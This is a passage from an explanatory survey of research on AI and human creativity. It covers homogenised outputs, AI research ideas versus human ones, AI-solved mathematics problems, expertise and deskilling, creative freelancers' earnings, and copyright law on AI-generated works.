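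Researchers now also have trouble making sure that the human work in a comparison was done by people. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), a study of 427 stories written in chains by people and AI, recorded whether participants typed or pasted their text and excluded stories that appeared without any typing. It also excluded several stories about a dragon and a world without pain. Participants in different chains had submitted them and were unlikely to have thought of the idea independently, so the researchers suspected an outside source.

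### Images and music

The best-known studies of images and music don't compare models with trained professionals in this way. Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee (2024) examined over four million artworks by more than 50,000 people on an art-sharing site. Artists who started using image generators produced about 25% more work, and viewers who saw their pictures were about 50% more likely to mark them as favourites. People wrote the prompts and decided which pictures to post, so these are results for artists using a new tool. Artists also chose whether to adopt it, and the most ambitious may have been the most eager to do so.

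In 2025 the music streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in eight countries to listen to three tracks and identify the AI music, and 97% failed. The result is strong evidence that listeners can't recognise AI music, but it doesn't show whether they like it as much as music made by people. Deezer has an interest in the result because it has built software to detect and label AI tracks.

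Zhou and Lee also measured how novel the pictures' subjects were. After artists adopted the generators, the most novel pictures became even more novel, but the average picture became less so. A tool can evidently help a few people explore while drawing most others towards familiar subjects.

### How each work can improve while variety falls

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found something similar for short stories in 2024. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. About 600 readers then rated the stories.

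Access to five AI-generated ideas raised the stories' ratings by about 8% for novelty and about 9% for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might want the story. The writers who scored lowest on a creativity test beforehand gained most. However, stories by people with access to AI were more alike than those by people without it, by about 11% with one idea and 9% with five. People still chose whether to ask for ideas and wrote every story themselves.

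These results are compatible because readers rate one story at a time, whereas variety is a property of the whole collection. As a made-up example, suppose ten people each write a metaphor for time, first alone and then with the same assistant.

| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings out of 10 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 7 for everyone |
| Average rating | 6 | 7 |
| Best rating | 9 | 7 |
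| What they compare time to | Ten different things | A river (eight people), a weaver, a thief |
| Effective number of comparisons | 10 | 1.9 |

The last row counts how many equally common comparisons would give the same amount of variety. If pᵢ is the share of people who use comparison i, the formula is:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

With the assistant, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives about 1.9. Six of the ten people wrote a better metaphor than before, and two did equally well. None could tell from their own page that most of the others had also written about a river. A teacher would be pleased with the average, but an editor who wanted one outstanding metaphor, or ten for an anthology, would have done better without the assistant.

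AI models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers and compared the lists, giving scores near 1 to answers close in meaning. One model's answers to the same request had an average score above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

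Jiang and colleagues warned that people who keep seeing such similar answers may come to think more alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that nobody had asked people to answer the same requests. Answers to one request share a topic and a format, so the software will rate them as similar even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format did not explain all of the similarity.

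They also repeated the best-known example with 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that offered just one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, close to the figure in the invented example. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. A user who asks for something less obvious can therefore get back some of the missing variety, though the similarity scores don't show whether the unusual answers are any good.

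*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes two earlier studies that did include human work. In 2024, Walsh and colleagues compared 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people. The models' poems were far more uniform and strongly favored rhyme, four-line stanzas, and "we" and related words. A 2025 study in the journal PNAS found that plot elements recur across a model's stories, while people rarely recreate one another's plots. These comparisons are better evidence than the similarity scores that models' writing is less varied than people's, although both studies cover older models.

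Most of these experiments give a model one request and no memory, so they may exaggerate how repetitive a long-running agent would be. For instance, the 13 agents on the simulated island diverged widely as they reread their own notes. Nobody has compared the variety among such agents with the variety among 13 people.

### Research ideas before and after the work

A research idea is a useful test of creativity because other people can carry it out and see whether it was any good. The first large study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), compared human and AI ideas without carrying them out. Stanford researchers recruited more than 100 specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Some wrote research ideas, and others judged these alongside ideas from an AI agent without knowing the source of each. The judges found the AI ideas more novel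 but slightly less feasible.

The researchers chose the topics, and the agent did the rest. It generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about 200 of them weren't duplicates. An agent can therefore seem highly original to someone who sees only its few best ideas, even when most of its output is repetitive.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 experienced researchers to carry out either a human idea or one from the agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each spent about 100 hours coding, running experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details, such as which dataset to use, but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

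| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Between the proposals and the finished work, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Harsher reviewing can't explain this, because the human ideas kept nearly the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. Reviewers of the finished work took more into account than reviewers of the proposals had, and they found weaknesses that weren't apparent in the proposals.

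The experiment gives much stronger evidence that the AI ideas lost their early lead than that they ended up worse than the human ideas. The human ideas scored significantly higher on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of one project aren't independent. With one average score per idea, none of the final differences was significant.

The ideas' scores on paper also poorly predicted their later scores. The AI ideas that had sounded more exciting tended to turn out less exciting. This is a problem for any agent that chooses its own projects by how promising they sound, and for people who do the same, since the misled judges were human experts.

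Systems have since begun to carry out their own ideas. *FARS* (2026) describes one that turns a research direction into a complete paper, with code and results. The system produced 166 papers on 67 narrow topics in AI research. Experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers, and the developers summarized the output as reviewable and "occasionally strong".

An automated reviewer gave the FARS papers an average of 5.0 out of 10, compared with 2.3 for papers from *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 system. Only about three of the FARS papers (1.8%) reached the reviewer's acceptance threshold of 6. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, so the automated score may also overlook the quality that matters most here.

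Machines have made real progress in taking research from idea to paper, but people still supplied the directions. FARS also doesn't repeat Si and colleagues' comparison, because it didn't put a group of human ideas through the same process. The closest recent test of judgement is METR's small exercise in designing AI evaluations, in which the models did badly.

### Mathematics and the people who posed the problems

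AI has gone furthest beyond skilled people in solving open mathematical problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked these problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. AI systems solved some of the 32 alone, and people solved others with heavy AI assistance. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026.

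Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so a machine's patience in searching for exceptions cannot explain these results. In August, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had already rejected the idea that models are good only at counterexamples. But in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) doubted that they were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, since such fast systems would then be producing a flood of results, as they were two months later.

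The many answers addressed questions that people had asked. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. The count of 32 couldn't have included a good new question from a machine, because a list of the most-discussed problems contains only questions that mathematicians have already found worth discussing.

The largest single release came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 AI-generated math papers on 372 open problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers completely solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%.

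People did little once OpenAI's model had a math problem to work on. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results each came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing use at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It is harder to know how much guidance each prompt contained, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

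In one of the papers, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the places where a certain function equals zero. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros in question lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and Riemann thought they all lie on the line at ½. The model proved that none lies beyond 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

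Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented but are less impressed by its originality, because the model described its own contribution as making two existing methods work together. That sounds like what Boden calls combinational creativity. Specialists had missed the combination for decades, so finding it is still an achievement.

Choosing and stating a problem can take skill, as solving it does. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website that AI developers have used as a test. Some of the problems are ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. A model that solves one of these ambiguous problems relies on both Erdős's choice and Bloom's interpretation.

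Another test used problems from everyday research instead of famous ones. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had encountered and solved in their own work. Four AI systems attempted them, and 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems received a passing answer. Solving such problems is closer to a mathematician's daily work, but the contributors had already decided which ones would help their research.

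Some mathematicians think the number of problems solved is a poor measure of mathematical work. 北京日报 (Beijing Daily), in *人工智能批量解题?* (2026), reports a joint statement by 25 Fields medallists, who object that AI companies treat hard problems as a measure of their models, while mathematicians want understanding. Xi Nanhua, president of the Chinese Mathematical Society, gave the newspaper the example of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Some two thousand years later, Leonhard Euler proved the same result by a different method, which opened up a new field, but a count of solved problems would leave out his proof because the result was already known.

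### Machines that look for questions

A system called FAR comes nearer to choosing its own problems. Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA fouille des milliers d'articles*, explains that researchers name a field and FAR searches the literature for open questions in it. In a trial on combinatorics, the study of arrangements and discrete structures, it worked as follows:

1. It started with 51,110 papers and identified 5,245 that belonged to the field.
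2. It extracted 6,453 conjectures and possible open problems from them, and kept 4,717 after checking whether anyone had solved them.
3. It attempted all 4,717 and produced 1,050 answers that it presented as new.
4. Other AI agents checked these and accepted 598.
5. A final stage picked 77 that seemed interesting enough to show to mathematicians.

FAR's developers then examined the 15 they considered most interesting. All 15 were correct, though somebody else had published one a few months earlier. Because the developers picked these 15, we can't assume that the other 62 are equally accurate.

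In this trial FAR narrowed 598 results to 77 by judging how interesting they were, but people had written the questions, named the field and made the final selection. The developers also judged their own system's results, which is weaker evidence than if other combinatorialists had taken up the questions.

Graffiti, a much older program, did produce a question that an outside expert found worth answering. Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote it in the 1980s to compare properties of networks and propose inequalities between them. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected network is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links among them. Fan Chung, a leading mathematician in the field, published a proof in 1988. Fajtlowicz had chosen which properties the program could compare, so it could not have produced conjectures about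 other subjects, such as prime numbers.

Language models don't have that restriction, but their freedom makes it hard to decide when to fix the wording of a conjecture. *MECA* (2026) points out that a system that fixes the wording too early may end up with a badly posed question. If it keeps adjusting the wording to suit the arguments it has, the conjecture may become trivial or prove to be already solved. MECA's agents therefore develop each conjecture together with a partial argument for it, and record exactly which step is still missing.

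Software can remove some bad conjectures by itself. One system covered in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) tests its proposals for counterexamples and uses any it finds to improve the next attempt, while another discards statements that a proof program can settle automatically. The paper's standard for a good conjecture is higher, because the conjecture must also be important enough to start new research. No program can check this when it makes the conjecture, since it depends on what other mathematicians do next.

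Cai Yunfeng, who researches applied mathematics and AI in Beijing, told 北京日报 that AI can propose conjectures but may not be able to judge which questions deserve study or which methods could lead to new theories. The program Graffiti shows that a machine can sometimes propose a good question. It is still unclear whether a machine can reliably tell its good questions from its bad ones, and mathematicians have much less evidence about this than about how well machines solve problems.

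*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a model only on mathematics published before a certain date and comparing its discoveries with those that people made afterwards. Researchers could test a model's questions in a similar way. They could ask a model trained only on work published by 1990 to propose 100 questions, without naming a field, and count how many mathematicians later took up. They could then do the same count for 100 questions from papers published in 1990. This would miss excellent questions that nobody happened to pursue, so experts would also need to assess the questions that weren't taken up, without knowing which list each came from.

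## What happens to human expertise, creative jobs and authorship

A model that produces better work than an expert may still need an expert to tell it what to do. Blind comparisons of finished work don't measure this, but researchers can study records of people directing agents to see whether people with more expertise get better results.

### What knowledge adds when an agent does the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions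 but only 20% of the execution decisions.

A model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. The rating measured knowledge of the task's subject, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which bookkeeping rules a program must enforce. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

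The strictest measure of success required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices met it in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher met it in 28% to 33%. The agent also took about 12 actions on its own for each expert prompt, compared with five for each novice prompt.

These figures offer some support to both sides of the argument about whether AI will make human expertise obsolete. People who knew their subject succeeded about twice as often as novices, even when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month. But most of that gain came from reaching the intermediate level, which accounted for 13 of the 18 percentage points if intermediate users were at the bottom of the range and experts at the top. An employer might reasonably question paying for an expert when an intermediate user does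 nearly as well.

Professional training in software made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Knowing how to write code has apparently lost much of its value in this setting, more than knowing what the code should do.

The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more knowledgeable. Anthropic also left out unattended use, which it says is a substantial share of activity, so the 70% figure covers only people who typed about four prompts per session. An always-on assistant makes many of the planning decisions itself, and the study can't show whether an expert owner would get more from it than a novice.

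Mastery may also matter more in creative work than in programming, because a competent program passes its tests, while a publisher looking for an outstanding novel has little use for a merely competent one.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human ability, includes an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI system and worsen them when the system was better. Most of the systems weren't generative, but the results suggest that experts' corrections may make a model's work worse in fields the model has already mastered.

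### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists have begun to produce ideas faster than they can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, of whom about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and about 25% said it had shrunk. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments.

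Scientists who saved time with AI gained just under seven hours a week on average, according to a survey reported in Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Nearly half of them spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. Respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users, and most of the survey's lead researchers work for Google.

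Knowing which hypotheses deserve a test becomes more valuable as the list of hypotheses grows, which fits the view that human judgement will remain important. However, many scientists may be short of laboratory time more than judgement, since even an excellent biologist has to wait for cells to grow and may have only one incubator.

AI systems may also learn to rank hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he was optimistic about AI systems scoring them for feasibility, novelty and expected value. He added that the study hadn't measured the quality of the untested ideas. Such scores could mislead, as human experts' scores for untested ideas did in Si and colleagues' experiment.

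AI already influences which questions scientists consider. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring a direction, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. About half the scientists in Codreanu's survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If so, people could still make the final choice, but from a more cautious set of options.

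### Whether people still learn the skills

People who direct agents well usually learned their subject by doing the work that agents now do. Beginners who never do that work may not learn the skill, and experts may lose theirs without practice, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. The evidence about beginners is much better than the evidence about experts.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Shen did the research on a programme run by Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

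In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. They describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone would need to supervise a coding agent. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience.

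Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or debug their code, and their three patterns of use each averaged below 40%. Another 12 asked it to explain concepts or code, and their three patterns each averaged 65% or higher. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin didn't test whether agents cause a greater loss than chatbots, but they expect so, because a person who doesn't have to write questions has even less reason to think about the problem.

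*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in a much simpler skill. People practised fractions with or without GPT-5, and those using it then lost access without warning. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. Much of this gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. As a result, the AI group lost six people and the other group lost 43.

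A second experiment selected participants using a test they took before anyone had AI. Those who then had AI solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it, a smaller gap than in the first experiment but still statistically significant. Participants who said they mainly took direct answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Nobody was paid more for correct answers, so some of the loss may reflect effort more than ability.

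Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave over 2,000 people a lesson in professional writing, then had some of them practise rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool. Those who used the tool put in less effort than people who practised alone, but afterwards they wrote better letters without AI, and their advantage was just as large a day later. People who only read a letter revised by the tool improved as much as those who practised with it, so people seem to have learned from the tool's examples.

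In another of these experiments, practice with AI improved the letters' ratings more than feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. However, the ratings measured how well each letter followed the five principles in the lesson, and the tool had been built to apply those same principles. When other judges chose which applicants they would interview, the two groups did equally well.

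Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for this task scored 6.7 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 5.1 points higher a week later. More of them cheated on the first test, which might explain up to a third of the gain on that test. Students who used AI to explain things kept most of their advantage. Those who had it do the writing produced better essays at the time, but this didn't lead to better essays later.

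Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found a small average benefit. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for learners, and the gains from settings where it coached them. This fits most of the evidence, but coaching can also harm creative skills. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, a 2024 pair of experiments with 1,100 people, participants who had received guidance from a language model did worse on later, unassisted creative tasks than those who had never had its help.

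An agent that does a whole job is at the unfavourable end of this range because it leaves its user the least to practise. Easy access may worsen the effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

The effect may also differ between beginners and experts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The elite users may have used AI differently, or they might have improved anyway.

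The best-known evidence that experts lose existing skills comes from medicine. Doctors at several centres began using software that points out possible polyps during colonoscopies. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that, in examinations done without the software, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared 795 earlier examinations with 648 later ones but had no group of doctors who never received the software, so changes in patients or workload could also have affected the result. Still, if lack of practice explains even half of the fall, hospitals have good reason to make doctors work without the software regularly.

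### Fewer commissions or lower pay

A freelancer's income depends on the number of commissions and the pay for each. Suppose a translator used to do 40 jobs a year at $200 each and now does 30 at $120, because clients send a machine translation to correct. The translator's income has fallen from $8,000 to $3,600. Losing a quarter of the jobs would have reduced it only to $6,000, so lower pay accounts for more than half of the loss. Studies that count only jobs would leave out the effect of lower pay.

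The evidence of lost commissions is clearest for writers. A 2025 study by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that posts for writing and coding jobs on a large freelancing site fell by 21% in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for work the model couldn't easily do. Posts for making images fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Comparing groups of jobs accounts for a general slump, which would have affected them all, but not for a problem specific to writing, such as publishers cutting their budgets because advertising revenue had fallen.

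An earlier study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou measured earnings as well. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the types of writing work most exposed to AI got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, so pay per job also fell, by roughly 3%. Freelancers with excellent records were no better protected, and may have lost more. This counts against the view that mastery will keep its value, though a good record on a freelancing site isn't the same as mastery of an art.

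Translators faced capable machine translation long before ChatGPT. In 2025, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American labour markets with different levels of Google Translate use and estimated that machine translation had prevented the creation of about 28,000 translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. The number of translators still grew, but more slowly than it otherwise would have, so the effect is easy to miss in total employment figures.

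Much of the evidence about illustrators comes from surveys. In early 2024, 26% of the illustrators and 36% of the translators who answered a survey by Britain's Society of Authors said generative AI had already cost them work, while 37% of the illustrators and 43% of the translators said it had reduced the value of their income. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 258 published novelists, 39% thought AI had already reduced their earnings. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such surveys, and illustrators seldom know why a client has stopped hiring them.

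Musicians' losses are harder to measure. Deezer reported in late 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that they attracted only about 0.5% of listening, much of it by bots. Streaming services usually divide revenue according to listening, so these tracks can have taken very little from other musicians on Deezer. The figures don't cover music for advertisements and hotel lobbies, whose buyers are less likely to care who composed it. CISAC, a federation of societies that collect royalties for creators, has an interest in the matter and has forecast that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028.

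Employees seem to have done better than freelancers, at least at first. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including journalism and marketing, and reported in 2025 that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. An employer can give a salaried writer other work, while a client can stop commissioning a freelancer they no longer need. Denmark's labour market may also differ from others.

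AI has probably reduced demand for routine freelance writing and pictures, and slowed the growth of translation work. The evidence that it has lowered pay is weaker, and the evidence that it has harmed musicians is the weakest. Nearly all the measured effects come from models far less capable than those of 2026, so the losses could be considerably larger now.

Contracts can protect pay better than they protect the number of jobs. Under the agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, a studio that gave a writer an AI-generated script to rework couldn't use the existing script as a reason to pay less, but it could still order fewer scripts. Many creative workers expect to have to adapt by themselves. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), they said AI could help them learn new skills faster, but that companies using it to replace people would get worse work.

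### Why a prompt doesn't make someone an author

Copyright lets an author stop others from copying a work, which gives buyers a reason to pay for it. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published a report on who, if anyone, is the author of AI output. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025) quotes the report's main conclusion that, with current, generally available technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control".

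Copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The US Copyright Office regards a prompt as closer to an idea, because the model determines how it is expressed. One example in the Office's report used a prompt for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The model determined the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

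Repeated prompting doesn't change this conclusion. The Office compares it to rolling the dice again, since the user waits for a result they like without controlling how the model produces it. Generating 100,000 images would therefore not make Bennett Miller their author in the Office's view, although Chiang was willing to consider him an artist. Effort doesn't matter either, because hard work alone doesn't earn copyright in the United States.

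According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), people can still hold copyright in parts of a work made with AI if their own work is perceptible in the output, or if they creatively arrange or modify the output. In 2025, for example, the Office registered the image *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because a person had selected, coordinated and arranged its many AI-generated parts.

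The main court case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court agreed in 2023. An appeals court upheld the decision in March 2025, pointing out that the Copyright Act assumes human authors throughout. For instance, the Act measures the term of protection from the author's death and lets a surviving spouse inherit rights.

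Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court that October, asking whether copyright could cover AI output made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (Artificial Inventor Project, *Thaler v Perlmutter*). The US Solicitor General urged the Court not to take the case (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). The Court declined it without comment on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

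The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agrees with it. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) stresses that the Court didn't address the ruling. Thaler had also argued that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine, but the appeals court declined to consider this argument because he had raised it too late. *Thaler* therefore establishes that a machine can't be the author, but not how much a person must do to become one.

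### When the agent also wrote the prompts

Suppose a baker tells an always-on assistant to "keep our advertising fresh". In October, the assistant decides on a poster about the night shift, writes a 600-word prompt for an image generator, makes 40 pictures and chooses one. The baker approves it.

Under the Office's approach, the baker has contributed even less than someone who wrote the prompt. A person who writes a long and original prompt may own its text, though not the resulting picture. Here the agent wrote the prompt, so the baker doesn't own the text either. The same would apply if the baker wrote a short prompt and an optimiser like GEPA replaced it with a longer one. Approving the output doesn't make the baker its author, because the Office rejects the argument that people become authors by adopting what a machine produces.

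| What the baker contributes | What American copyright would probably protect |
|---|---|
| The standing instruction and approval | Nothing |
| A long, original prompt | Perhaps the prompt's text, but not the picture |
| A drawing that remains visible in the poster | The visible parts of the drawing |
| A poem added to the finished picture | The poem |
| A calendar made from 12 of the 40 pictures | The selection and arrangement, but not each picture |

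No American court has ruled on this exact case, so the table applies the Office's reasoning. The Office limited its conclusion to current technology and might reach a different one about tools that gave users close control. Self-prompting usually gives users less control, because the agent makes more of the choices.

The baker might also struggle to prove who did what. Applicants must disclose any substantial AI-generated material, but after months of joint work a person may not remember which ideas or lines were theirs. Logs of who wrote each piece of text would help, though they could also show that the owner had written much less than they thought.

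These copyright rules give some buyers a reason to employ people. A film studio that lets an agent design its main character may be unable to stop others from copying the design, so it might pay an artist to draw one. A hotel that needs background music doesn't have this reason, because it doesn't need to stop others from copying the music. The law doesn't require the artist to be highly skilled, since a modest amount of original expression is enough for copyright.

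British law could give the baker's poster more protection. A 1988 Act allows a computer-generated work with no human author to have copyright for 50 years. The work's legal author is the person "by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are undertaken". The Act doesn't require this person to write a prompt, so a standing instruction might be enough.

The difficulty is deciding who made the arrangements. The baker set up the assistant and gave it a purpose, but its developer built the system that did everything else. In the main British case, decided in 2006, a court treated the designer of an arcade pool game as the person who had made the arrangements for the pictures on its screen, although the player's shots determined which pictures appeared. By analogy, the assistant's developer might have the better claim, unless its terms of service passed any rights to the user.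 But the baker did more than the player, because the baker chose to have advertisements made.

British copyright also requires such a work to be original, and courts increasingly judge originality by the author's free and creative choices. A work with no human author may fail that test, in which case the 1988 rule would protect very little. The British government asked in a consultation that opened in December 2024 whether to abolish the rule.
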